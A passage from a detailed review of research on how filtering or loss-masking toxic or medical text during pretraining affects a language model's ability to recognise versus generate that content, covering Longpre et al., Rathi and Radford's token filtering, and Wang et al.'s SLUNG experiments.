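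If the two rows are repeat measurements of the same thing, a single score is typically off by about 0.9 points. Two models' four-test averages could then easily differ by 0.6 or 0.7 points by chance, which is roughly the drop from the filters at 0.95 and 0.9. The filters at 0.7 and 0.5 lowered scores by about 1.5 points on average, somewhat outside the range of chance. This estimate of chance variation is rough, because it comes from only four pairs of scores and assumes that the errors are independent.

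On both corpora, average recognition also fell at every step from the lightest of the five classifier filters to the strictest, a pattern that doesn't depend on the baseline. If filtering made no difference, the chance of the five models lining up in that order would be 1 in 120 for each corpus. Stricter filtering therefore probably lowers recognition, though the size of the loss at any mild threshold is uncertain.

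The choice of baseline makes little difference to the result at the 0.3 threshold on C4. Measured against the second baseline, the overall loss would be 5.1 percent instead of 5.2, because that baseline is higher on one test and lower on the others. The DynaHate losses would still be 5.3 and 7.9 points. The loss on Social Bias Frames is less certain, since 1.8 points is slightly less than the gap between the baselines. Results on the Pile give it some support, because the score there fell with every stricter threshold, from 90.7 to 88.4.

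### Whether less data explains the losses

A toxicity filter also leaves less text to train on. In this experiment, unfiltered C4 contained 226 billion tokens, and the version filtered at a threshold of 0.3 contained 137 billion. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller dataset might explain why filtering also hurt question answering.

The filtered models probably trained for as long as the unfiltered one. The paper gives a single pretraining length of 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens. If every model trained for that long, the one trained on all of C4 never finished a full pass, while the one trained on the most heavily filtered version went through its corpus about 1.3 times, so it saw less varied text and some of it more than once.

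Results from the quality filter show that removing a lot of text need not hurt recognition. The strictest setting kept only 45.6 percent of C4, or 103 billion tokens, yet recognition rose by 1.8 percent. Longpre and colleagues captioned these results as a decrease in recognition, but this appears to be a mistake, since their numbers and discussion both show an increase. Against the other unfiltered baseline, the gain would still be 1.6 percent.

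This comparison is suggestive but not a clean control, because a quality filter is designed to remove text that teaches a model little. It shows that a developer can discard half of C4 without harm by choosing the right half. Toxicity filters tend to remove different text. Longpre and colleagues found that the most toxic documents in both corpora scored higher for quality than the least toxic ones. In the Pile, this was partly because books are well edited but contain a lot of profanity and sex. Deleting documents at random until 60.8 percent of C4 remained would have isolated the effect of quantity, but Longpre and colleagues didn't train a model that way.

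They did train models on the Pile with one kind of source left out at a time, which is the closest substitute. The table compares some of these models with the toxicity filters.

| Removed from the Pile | Share of text removed | Recognition | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Biomedical papers | 14.9% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −1.5 | −5.2 |
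| General web pages | 26.9% | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Documents scoring above 0.5 for toxicity | 19.3% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| Documents with a listed word | 29.3% | −1.6 | −28.0 |

The toxicity filter at 0.5 reduced recognition by 1.6 percent. Removing all the code and mathematics took out as much text but didn't harm recognition. Removing the books took out a third as much text but did almost as much damage as the filter. The kind of text a developer removes therefore matters far more than the amount.

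But the same table weakens the claim that a model needs toxic text in particular. Leaving out the general web pages hurt recognition slightly more than either toxicity filter did, and those pages were only about 1.1 times as toxic as the average for the Pile. Longpre and colleagues attribute the damage from losing web pages and books to the loss of the toxic text in them. They may be right, since removing over a quarter of the corpus removes a lot of toxic text even if the toxic share of the remainder barely changes. It is equally possible that a model learns to recognize abuse largely from ordinary writing about how people treat one another, which is far more common in web pages and novels than in code and biomedical papers. A toxicity filter that deletes whole documents removes a lot of this writing along with the toxic text.

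If a model needs abusive text in its training data to learn to recognize abuse, every effective toxicity filter will make the model somewhat worse at recognizing it. A filter that removed only the abusive sentences could avoid most of this damage if the model needs the surrounding prose instead.

Longpre and colleagues tested the C4 models on 27 question-answering datasets, a rough measure of general ability, and the strictest toxicity filter lowered the average score by 2.7 percent. Recognition fell by less than that on ToxiGen (1.0 percent) and Social Bias Frames (2.0 percent), so a general weakening of the model could explain both losses. Recognition fell much more on the two rounds of DynaHate, by 7.8 and 10.2 percent. Part of this may still be a loss of general robustness, since scores on question-answering sets built from small, deliberately difficult edits fell by 3.5 percent, more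 than the average. However, that drop is less than half the loss on either round of DynaHate.

A developer can therefore be fairly confident that removing about 40 percent of a web corpus for toxicity will make a model of this size worse at detecting adversarially written hate speech, even after extensive fine-tuning. The size of the loss is uncertain, because it was about 3 points on one corpus and 7 to 9 on the other. The losses on ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames are too small to distinguish from a general decline, and the losses from the two lightest filters are too small to distinguish from noise.

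### The inverse filter

Longpre and colleagues advise developers who want good performance on toxic text to use an inverse filter, because it gave the best score on all four recognition tests in the toxicity experiment. The evidence for this advice is weak. The largest gain was on Social Bias Frames, where the inverse-filtered model scored 93.2, but the second unfiltered model scored 93.1. The gains on DynaHate, of 1.0 and 1.5 points, are about as large as the difference between the two unfiltered models' scores.

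The inverse filter also improved question answering by about 1.7 percent on average, slightly more than it improved recognition. If the extra share of toxic text were responsible for the gain, recognition would probably have improved most. The documents that Perspective scores as least toxic may instead be poor training material, for example because they contain little connected prose. Longpre and colleagues did not examine the removed documents closely enough to settle this.

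A developer could get similar recognition from the strictest quality filter. It equalled or beat the inverse filter on three of the four tests and trailed it by 0.1 points on the other. The quality filter raised toxic generation by 9.6 percent, compared with 15.6 percent for the inverse filter. These percentages use different baselines, but the raw scores also favour the quality filter. The model produced at least one toxic continuation for 44.7 percent of non-toxic prompts after quality filtering and 49.6 percent after inverse filtering.

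Neither result rules out a benefit from training on much more toxic text than the inverse filter supplied. The filter removed 7.8 percent of the corpus, which raised the share of everything else by only about a twelfth. Li and colleagues changed the mixture far more when they added 4chan posts.

### Gopher and other larger models

Discussions of filtering sometimes cite DeepMind's report on its Gopher models, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), for the same claim. But the report compares models of different sizes, including the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, rather than filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. Given a few labelled examples from Civil Comments in the prompt, larger models classified comments better, with AUROC reaching about 0.76. Larger models also wrote more toxic continuations of toxic prompts, and the researchers suggest that this tendency may help a model detect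 toxicity.

That is a correlation across model sizes, and larger models improve at most tasks. It doesn't show that a model detects abuse better because it writes more of it, or that filtering would have made detection worse. According to Longpre and colleagues, Gopher's developers had screened their web data with SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content. Recognition therefore improved with size on data that had been filtered to some extent, though nobody knows how the same models would have done without the filtering.

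In the Gopher experiments, toxicity no longer rose with model size when the researchers gave the models a prompt describing a respectful and polite assistant. For most prompts, it fell slightly as size increased. This shows that a larger model's greater tendency to write abuse can be changed. However, the researchers did not test whether the prompt affected the models' ability to classify comments, so the result isn't evidence that recognition survives such control.

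Later surveys can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) states that toxicity filtering reduces a model's ability to identify toxic text, but it cites only Longpre and colleagues for this claim. A limited search found no replications on larger models from 2025 or 2026. Longpre and colleagues did not release their models or code, so checking the result requires repeating the pretraining.

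The result of a replication is hard to predict. A larger model trained on far more text might learn enough about abuse from news, fiction and discussion to make up for what a filter removed. But Longpre and colleagues found that another effect of pretraining data grew with model size. Pretraining on text from the wrong years hurt their 1.5-billion-parameter model about five times as much as a 20-million-parameter model, even after both had been fine-tuned on text from the right years. They did not run the toxicity experiments on the smaller model, so there is no such comparison for recognition. They also tested only fine-tuned classifiers. They suspect that prompted models would show similar losses, but say their experiments cannot establish this.

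## Can a model recognize a subject it was never trained to write about?

Longpre and colleagues found that heavy filtering made a model worse at detecting hate speech. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medicine did much less harm to recognition. Their models could hardly answer a medical question but could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as models trained on everything. This is probably because a model can detect that a text is unlike what it learned to write, even if it doesn't understand the text. That may be enough for refusing questions about a whole subject, but it is a poor basis for moderation, which requires telling a threat from an insult and recognizing when context makes ordinary words abusive.

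Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They counted clinical information, physiology, virology and neurology as medical, but not psychology, public health or everyday mentions of the body.

### Three ways to withhold medicine

The experiment compared an unfiltered baseline with models trained under three treatments, at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In a report on a football match, a classifier might mark the last two words of "The goalkeeper went to hospital with a ruptured spleen" as medical.

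- Document filtering removes a page only if the page as a whole is medical. The match report would stay, and the model would learn to predict "ruptured spleen" like any other words.
- Loss masking, the masked form of context-only training, keeps the whole sentence but drops the loss on "ruptured spleen".
- Token removal replaces each medical token with a special marker, so the model can see that something is missing but not what it was.

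Rathi and Radford first needed labels for individual tokens. They used a tool that breaks the activations of Google's Gemma 2 model into thousands of features, and picked out 600 related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels, and it reached an F1 of 0.89 on held-out web pages. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" is a medical word in an article about flu but not in one about computer security.

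Only about 23 percent of documents contained no medical words. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of harmless text and leaves many medical words in place.

Token removal damaged medical ability far more than document filtering did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects. Their written answers could be absurd. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

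The treatments also differed in how easily fine-tuning could undo them. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the baseline did. The model trained with loss masking needed about twice as many tokens as the one trained with document filtering, and the one trained with token removal needed about four times as many as the loss-masking model. This is some evidence on how well masking holds up against an attacker, a question Wang and colleagues left open. Masking was harder to undo than document filtering, but a model that had read the medical words still learned to predict them much faster than one that had never seen them.

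### Telling medical text from other text

Rathi and Radford tested recognition by fitting linear probes to each model's activations, using about two million labelled tokens, to classify tokens as medical or non-medical. Token filtering (their term for masking and removal together) made the probes less accurate than the baseline's in the smallest models. The gap closed as the models grew, and overall the filtered models were only marginally worse.

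So a model can lose most of its ability to answer medical questions and still carry nearly all the information needed to recognize one. But the test was easy in two ways. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a probe can identify medical text from words like "catheter" and "thrombus" without any information about what they mean. The probe's labels also came from the same process that decided which tokens to withhold, so they marked almost exactly the boundary that training had drawn. The probe could therefore do well even if the model only encoded which words it had never learned to write.

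### Telling one branch of medicine from another

Rathi and Radford ran a harder test in which a probe had to distinguish neurology text from infectious disease text, both taken from medRxiv, a site for medical papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Because both kinds of text are medical, the probe needs information about how the two specialties differ. The models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than the baseline on this test, but about as well as the baseline when the probe only had to separate either specialty from non-medical text.

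Document filtering didn't cause this damage, probably because the remaining pages still contained scattered medical words. A model trained on those pages could still learn about strokes and malaria from match reports and biographies that mentioned them.

The result covers only models of 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the main experiments. The gap on the easier test closed as models got larger, but nobody knows whether this one would. Rathi and Radford also discuss masking and removal together, which leaves open whether masking does as much harm as removal. There is reason to expect less harm from masking, because a masked model still gets "stroke" and "malaria" as input and can learn from the words that follow them, while a model trained with token removal gets the same marker in place of both words.

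### Refusing medical questions

Probes don't show whether a model can act on the information they find. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions from HealthSearchQA in one sentence and to answer questions from Alpaca, a general set from which they had removed the medical questions. They then tested the models on new questions from both sets, using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which replies were refusals, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

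Token removal worked best. The model trained with it refused about twice as many medical questions as the baseline, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the baseline, also with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so it had not learned when to refuse.

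That failure depended partly on the form of the refusal. In a second version of the experiment, the models had to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then rarely refused ordinary questions and lagged only slightly on medical ones. Token removal still did clearly better, and masking matched the baseline. The document-filtered model probably had the information it needed to sort the questions in both versions but used it poorly in the first.

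Lee and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since models that had learned the hazardous biology refused more selectively. But they tested whether a model would still answer legitimate biology questions, whereas Rathi and Radford's ordinary questions were unrelated to medicine. A model may find it easier to refuse a whole subject if it knows little about it, but it needs some knowledge of the subject to refuse only the dangerous part.

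### Whether unfamiliarity explains the results

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models distinguish tokens they learned to write from tokens they didn't. Under token removal, nearly all medical words fall into the second group, so refusal training can rely on this sharp distinction. The baseline lacks it and has to learn which questions are about medicine.

This explanation fits most of the results. Neurology and infectious disease should be about equally unfamiliar to a model trained with token removal, which would explain why the probes struggled to separate them. It also makes sense that masking didn't improve refusals, because a model trained with masking still reads medical words throughout its training, so they should stand out less.

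It doesn't explain why document filtering did worse than no filtering when the models had to write out their refusals. Half-familiar medical words might have given the filtered models a confusing signal, but the unfiltered models did better without any signal from unfamiliarity.

The term "untrained tokens" must also be somewhat loose. Tokenizers split rare words into pieces that occur in other words too, and Rathi and Radford designed their labels to cover whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", in which two of the three words are common. A model that spots such phrases must be responding to unfamiliar combinations of words as well as unfamiliar words.

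A more direct test would be to withhold two unrelated subjects, say medicine and cooking, and teach the model to refuse only medical questions. If the model is relying on unfamiliarity, it should start refusing questions about recipes too. Rathi and Radford didn't run this experiment, but they drew a similar conclusion from their probes, that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several withheld subjects.

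### Genomes and computer code

Few other studies test recognition after filtering. The closest parallels come from genome models, which learn to predict DNA sequences much as language models learn to predict text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, feared misuse, so they left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes fitted to Evo 2 could still predict some properties of these viruses. The correlations were modest, but stronger than those from a text model that had never trained on genomes.

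These properties vary among the excluded viruses, so they couldn't have been predicted from unfamiliarity alone. Evo 2 probably learned something from other genomes that also applies to viruses. A language model trained without abusive text could similarly learn about contempt or intimidation from novels and news, which might preserve some of the finer distinctions.

*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 genome models on classifying viruses. In one task, models assigned viruses to groups, from kingdom down to family, without labelled examples from the same genus. LucaVirus, a model trained on many kinds of virus, reached an average F1 of 75.9. The largest Evo 2 model, whose training data included no viruses except those that infect bacteria, reached 58.5. A small network with no pretraining scored higher than Evo 2, at 66.1.

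Yet AIDO.DNA, a model whose training data included no viruses, scored 69.9. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned from remnants of viruses in their hosts' genomes. Text filters leave similar remnants when they remove abusive pages but keep news reports that quote them.

AIDO.DNA's mistakes clustered among closely related families. It looks as if the model recognizes broad groups but not the finer differences within them, though close relatives are hard for any classifier to separate. The models also differ in size, design and training data, so the missing viruses may not be the cause.

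In a somewhat better controlled comparison, Ye and colleagues trained two existing model designs on a new corpus in which about a third of the sequences were viral. On the same task, one improved from 35.6 to 53.7 and the other from 33.6 to 58.4. The rest of the training data also changed, so the gains can't all be attributed to the viral sequences.

A filtered model may also need very little exposure to catch up. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a corpus without code in the programming language Rust. It predicted 51.7 percent of Rust terms correctly, compared with 76.4 percent for an unfiltered model. Once the researchers switched it to the unfiltered corpus, it closed half of this gap within 9.4 million tokens. The unfiltered model needed 450 million tokens from the start of its training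 to reach the same accuracy.

The Rust experiment measured prediction, not recognition. If recognition returns as quickly as prediction did, a developer could filter out a subject and then restore recognition with a small amount of later training. But if the subject is abuse, ordinary training on the missing text would teach the model to write it, which the filtering was meant to prevent.

### Why toxic text is different

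The biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed is a subject, like medicine. Filters for toxic text, by contrast, most often target hateful or toxic discourse and explicit sexual content, according to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such filters. People can express hate in a conversation about any subject.

Rathi and Radford use this difference to reconcile their results with the less reassuring findings of Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues. A model trained on filtered text will still have learned most of the words that abusers use, just not in abusive contexts, so it can't rely on those words being unfamiliar to detect abuse.

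Imagine a filter that has hidden one slur everywhere in the training data. The comments below are invented.

| Comment | Contains an unfamiliar word? | What a moderator should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Get out, you [SLUR]" | Yes | Hate speech |
| "He called me a [SLUR], so I blocked him" | Yes | A complaint from the target |
| "We know where your daughter goes to school" | No | Probably a threat |
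| "Your family should be in a zoo" | No | An insult, possibly a racist one |

A model that relied on unfamiliarity would treat the first two comments alike and miss the other two. It would also be unable to tell the threat from the insult, although a moderator might call the police about the threat and only delete the insult.

A model that learns to write a word only in its everyday sense can miss its other meanings. In one example, Rathi and Radford asked models how to tell a cold from Covid. The baseline listed symptoms, but all three filtered models explained a cold at least partly in terms of low temperatures. Since the classifier judges words in context, it would mostly have flagged "cold" where it meant the illness and not where it described the weather. A model that knows "vermin" only from texts about pest control could likewise fail to recognize it as an insult.

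This is a single question, and it tests answering rather than classification. Still, the model trained with loss masking made the same mistake, although it must have read about colds many times. Reading a word in context doesn't guarantee that a model can use what the context implied.

The results of Longpre and colleagues fit this account only partly. Their strictest filter barely lowered the ToxiGen score, though fine-tuning may have hidden a larger loss. Under this account, filtering should have lowered the score much more, because ToxiGen contains almost no slurs and so unfamiliar words should be little help.

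Toxicity filters may also be too inaccurate to keep a model unfamiliar with abuse. Rathi and Radford's classifier scored far higher on medical tokens than Mendu and colleagues' HarmFormer did on pages of hate and violence, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable. *DETER* (2026), a paper on another way to suppress medical knowledge, cites earlier work showing that a model quickly gets better at predicting text on a filtered subject when even a few documents slip through. If the same is true of abuse, an imperfect filter will harm the model's ability to recognize abuse less than a perfect one would, but will also do less to prevent the model from generating it.

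Rathi and Radford suspect that their findings extend to filtering for vaguer qualities, such as a model's character, and cite the toxicity filters of Longpre and colleagues as an example. Their findings about lost ability might carry over, but by their own explanation, the reassuring result about recognition probably would not.

Models can also produce harmful output after training on harmless data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained only on pictures that a safety classifier had passed still produced unsafe images. When those pictures were real web photographs, 23.1 percent of the output was unsafe. The paper attributes this mainly to the generators' ability to combine elements of individually safe pictures. If language models combine ordinary words into insults in the same way, a model trained on filtered text could write an insult that it can't recognize.

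## Does context-only training preserve recognition and hold back generation?

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found only one experiment that tests context-only training on toxic text, and no replication or published critique of it. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the method, ran the experiment. Their models recognized toxic comments better after training with toxic sentences only as context than after normal training on the same sentences, and the text they generated was less toxic. The recognition result is surprising because normal training provides the same signals as context-only training and also trains the model to predict the toxic sentences. The result may partly reflect how the researchers tested the models. The evidence that context-only training holds back generation is stronger, since it also made models less likely to generate the names of invented authors and,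 in a separate study, email signatures.

### Five versions of the end of training

Wang and colleagues used OLMo 1B, whose developers published copies of its weights from many points in training. They took the second-to-last copy, number 737 of 738, and reran the final 1,020 steps with the original settings. Those steps cover about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 0.14 percent of the model's training if the copies are evenly spaced, so running only this stretch saved computing time. They chose OLMo partly because its corpus, Dolma, had already been filtered for toxicity, so most of what the models learned about abuse should come from the text the researchers added.

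The researchers replaced randomly chosen documents from the original data with Reddit documents from March to December 2023 that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. The Reddit documents made up about 212 million tokens, or 5 percent of the total. Dolma's sentence classifier then sorted their sentences into harmless, possibly toxic and definitely toxic, and the five versions of the model differ in how training treated each group.

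| Version | Harmless sentences (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmless Reddit text only | Normal loss | Absent | Absent |
| Normal training | Normal loss | Normal loss | Normal loss |
| Masked SLUNG | Normal loss | Context only | Context only |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Normal loss | Normal loss | Penalized |

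The most useful comparison is between masking and training on the harmless sentences alone. Both models learn to predict the same kind of Reddit sentences, but only the one trained with masking also reads the toxic sentences around them. The comparison is imperfect because deleting the toxic sentences leaves gaps in the conversations, and a model may learn less from a conversation with gaps regardless of what was removed.

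The researchers trained each new version three times, changing the order of the data and the selection of Reddit documents each time. The original OLMo 1B is a single model.

### Recognition and generation after training

Wang and colleagues measured recognition by training linear probes on Civil Comments and averaging the results of three probes for each model. They measured generation by using Perspective to score the models' outputs on 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They give the scores only in a plot, but they describe most of the order in the text.

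| Version | Recognition | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | Lowest | Lowest |
| Harmless Reddit text only | No improvement | Below normal training |
| Normal training | Below both SLUNG versions | Highest |
| Masked SLUNG | Above normal training | Below normal training |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Above normal training | Below normal training |

The paper's text describes both SLUNG versions as Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model in the comparison did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. It doesn't rank the two against each other, but unless they tied, the one that recognized toxicity better also generated more of it.

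Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that SLUNG improves recognition without increasing the generation of toxic text. Their results support a slightly weaker claim. The original model, which had never read the added documents, had the lowest toxicity score, and both SLUNG versions scored somewhat higher. A developer who cares only about toxic output would still do best to leave out the added documents.

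Longpre and colleagues left open whether a model learns about abuse from abusive text itself or from ordinary writing about how people treat one another. Harmless Reddit text didn't improve recognition, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a model needs exposure to toxic text. That seems right for a model near the end of its training, which has already been trained on a vast amount of ordinary prose and can't gain much from another 97 million tokens of it. Ordinary prose may still be important earlier in training.

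The generation test probably makes all the models look safer than they would be in use. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. If a model gives a harmless word a probability of 60 percent and an insult 5 percent, greedy decoding never produces the insult, while 25 random draws have a 72 percent chance of producing it at least once. This matters especially for masking, which doesn't penalize the insult and may leave it with a moderate probability. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, avoided greedy decoding because earlier work had found that it misses many of the passages a model has memorized.

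### Effects on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity on ordinary text that the models hadn't seen. Lower values mean better predictions.

| Version | Dolma | Harmless Reddit documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | not applicable | 18.78 |
| Harmless Reddit text only | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| Normal training | 10.83 | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | 10.82 | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 10.83 | 17.91 |

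None of the methods harmed predictions of Dolma text. On harmless Reddit documents, masking did as well as training on harmless sentences alone, with a gap of 0.05 that is within the margin of error. Unlikelihood did clearly worse than masking, with a perplexity about 4.5 percent higher, though it still beat the original model. The researchers suggest that the unlikelihood penalty pushes the model away from anything that resembles Reddit. If so, the unlikelihood model may write less abuse than the normally trained one partly because it writes less like a Reddit user in general.

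Measuring perplexity on harmless sentences that follow abuse could have tested the theory behind SLUNG more directly. If reading an insult helps a model predict the reaction to it, masking should improve predictions of those sentences, and deleting the abuse from the input should make those predictions worse. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity only on harmless documents, so their results show that masking does no damage, but not whether the models use toxic sentences to predict what follows.

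### Changing the amount of toxic text

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. They trained each model once, on a billion tokens in total, so the toxic documents made up almost a third of the data at the highest amount.

With both normal training and masking, recognition improved consistently as the amount of toxic text grew. Toxic output also grew, but much less with masking. At small amounts, masking and unlikelihood both balanced recognition and safety better than normal training did, while at large amounts masking had the advantage. This pattern across several amounts is better evidence than any single comparison among these models, because a steady rise is unlikely to happen by chance. With only one run per model, though, the researchers couldn't tell how much any one result would change if they repeated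 the run.

Toxic output probably rises under masking because the classifier misses some abusive sentences, and perhaps also because the harmless sentences in abusive threads are cruder than average. Either way, a developer who added a lot more toxic text would need a more accurate classifier to keep toxic output at the same level.

Wang and colleagues then briefly fine-tuned the models from the main experiment to follow instructions, using 150,000 examples from the public dataset Tulu V2. Recognition improved in every model, including those trained without added toxic text, and the two SLUNG versions still had the best balance between recognizing toxic text and not generating it. The researchers did not test whether this advantage lasts after training on human preferences, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests.

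### Facts about authors the model can't name

The second experiment by Wang and colleagues tests, without probes, whether models can answer questions using what they learned from masked text. Their motive was copyright, since a developer may want a model to know about a protected work without reproducing it.

The researchers used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors that was built for research on making models forget. Because the authors don't exist, a model can't have read about them before. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone and treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. One answer begins "Roshni Rahman is best known for her work in the genre of Chick Lit". Under masking, the model was trained to predict the genre with her name in the context, but not to predict the name itself.

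The researchers then asked the models the questions and counted how often a response contained any invented author's first or last name. GPT-4o judged whether the response was fully correct or gave at least some correct information that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Names an author | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B before fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
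| Normal fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The clearest evidence that a model can learn from tokens it never has to predict comes from a question about Roshni Rahman. Asked what Rahman is best known for, the masked model replied that "she" writes Chick Lit, while the untuned model called her an Indian actress. To answer correctly, the masked model had to connect her name with her genre, which it could have learned to do only by reading the name as context.

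But masking produced worse answers than normal training, whereas in the toxicity experiment it produced better recognition. Normal training raised the share of fully correct answers from the untuned model's 3.5 percent. Masking kept about 70 percent of that gain and unlikelihood about 76 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Some of the loss may be an artefact of the grading. The reference answers usually include the author's name, and GPT-4o may have marked a response as incomplete for leaving it out. The researchers checked GPT-4o's verdicts against their own on only 15 responses, all from the normally trained model, so the check is weak evidence of how GPT-4o graded answers without names.

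The untuned model had never read about these authors, and it named them often mostly because it copied their names from the question. The masked model rarely did so, even though its question also contained the name. For copyright this is harmless and perhaps convenient, since an answer can begin with "she" instead.

For toxic text, the same behavior could be a problem. Someone who asks a model which word in a message is a slur needs the model to repeat it, and a moderator may want the model to quote the sentence that contains a threat. A model that avoids flagged words even when the user supplies them would struggle with both requests. Nobody has tested whether masking has this effect on toxic words. The effect might be weaker for them, because the TOFU models trained on the answers three times in concentrated fine-tuning, while the toxic sentences were a small part of a much larger stream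 of training data.

### How masking suppresses a word without penalizing it

Wang and colleagues call it notable that masking suppressed names although no loss applied to them. This happens because training still raises the probability of harmless words that appear in the same kind of position in other answers. Since the probabilities of all possible words must add up to 1, the probability of a name falls.

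Let q(x | c) be how often token x follows context c in the training text, and let r(x | c) be the share of those cases that the classifier flags. With enough training and a large enough model, masking leads to

p(x | c) = q(x | c) · (1 − r(x | c)) / Σ over y of q(y | c) · (1 − r(y | c))

The model learns which tokens usually come next, counting only those the classifier passed. Suppose 60 percent of answers begin with a name, 30 percent with "he" or "she", and 10 percent with something else. Normal training would move the model towards those proportions. If the classifier flags every name, masking would move it towards 0, 75 and 25 percent instead. If the classifier misses one name in ten, the share for names would be about 13 percent.

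The formula also suggests where masking should fail, though no experiment has checked this. If the classifier flags everything that follows a certain context, the fraction is zero over zero. Training then gives the model no guidance about what to write there, so it keeps whatever tendencies it already had. The toxicity experiment likely has many such contexts in its toxic sentences, because its classifier flags whole sentences. After "You are a worthless", almost any ending leaves the sentence toxic, so the model gets no practice in ending it harmlessly.

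A toxic prompt from RealToxicityPrompts is this kind of context, since it is the first half of an insulting sentence. Masking should therefore suppress abuse less when the prompt is already abusive than when it is harmless. Wang and colleagues report one score for all 2,000 prompts, but separate scores for abusive and harmless prompts would show whether this happens.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments on corrupted text suggest one possible remedy. In one condition, the model reads a wrong word in its input but learns to predict the original word at that position. A developer could similarly leave an insult in the input and train the model to predict a harmless word in its place. Unlike masking, this would teach the model what to write there. But every flagged word would need a harmless replacement, and nobody seems to have tried this on toxic text.

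### Why masking might beat normal training at recognition

Wang and colleagues don't explain why their masked models recognized toxic comments better than normally trained ones, and other evidence suggests that masking would weaken recognition. In the Othello experiment by Rofin and colleagues, a model represented features more strongly if they also helped with the next prediction. The model that Lee and colleagues trained to predict hazardous answers after a marker wrongly refused only 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 for a model that learned only to refuse. Predicting harmful text seems to help a model distinguish it more precisely from harmless text, although Lee and colleagues didn't compare this with masking.

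One explanation is that SLUNG gives the model extra information about which sentences are toxic. Researchers have to label sentences before masking them, and the labels affect training by determining where the loss is masked. The normally trained model never receives this information. These labels and those in Civil Comments both trace back to Jigsaw, so SLUNG models may do well partly because they have learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. To test this, a researcher could mask an equal number of randomly chosen sentences and see whether the advantage disappears. Testing the existing models on DynaHate, whose labels come from a different source, would also help.

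This explanation fits the unlikelihood version particularly well, because penalizing flagged sentences is close to training the model as a toxicity classifier. The unlikelihood version's good recognition score is therefore weak evidence that models learn about abuse by reading it as context. The masked version tests that idea better.

The result may also depend on the probe reading the last layer. In a transformer such as OLMo, the last layer's output at each position is used only to predict the next token, and later positions can't read it. Normal training shapes that output to predict the next word of the insult, while masking the next token gives it no training signal. Normal training might therefore have pushed out some information about the comment as a whole that masking left in place. If so, a probe of an earlier layer would have recognized toxicity just as well in the normally trained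 model. The opposite effect is also possible, since a layer that predicts insults well may carry a strong signal of toxicity. Probing every layer would show which effect occurred, and it would take little compute.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, because toxic text was most unfamiliar to the original OLMo 1B, the version that did worst. Rathi and Radford had used unfamiliarity to explain how their filtered models detected medical text.

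Chance is a smaller concern, though how much it matters depends on the size of the gap. If the true AUROC were 0.85, an estimate from one test on 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments would typically be off by about 0.9 points. Averaging nine independent tests, three for each of three runs, would reduce that to about 0.3 points. Differences between training runs would add to this error, and three runs give only a rough estimate of their size.

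Kosireddy and Lucas found a similar oddity in much simpler text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, on business emails. They had inserted the phrase "milk represent particular" into 100 of the emails and added a sentence at the end of each marking it as modified. The model was supposed to write that sentence whenever it saw the phrase. It did so in 75 percent of samples after normal training and in 89 percent after training with the loss on the phrase masked. They trained only one model of each kind and warn that the difference may come from their settings and small samples. Still, in two unrelated experiments, models trained with masking used the masked text at least as well as models trained normally.

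### Late exposure and a single small model

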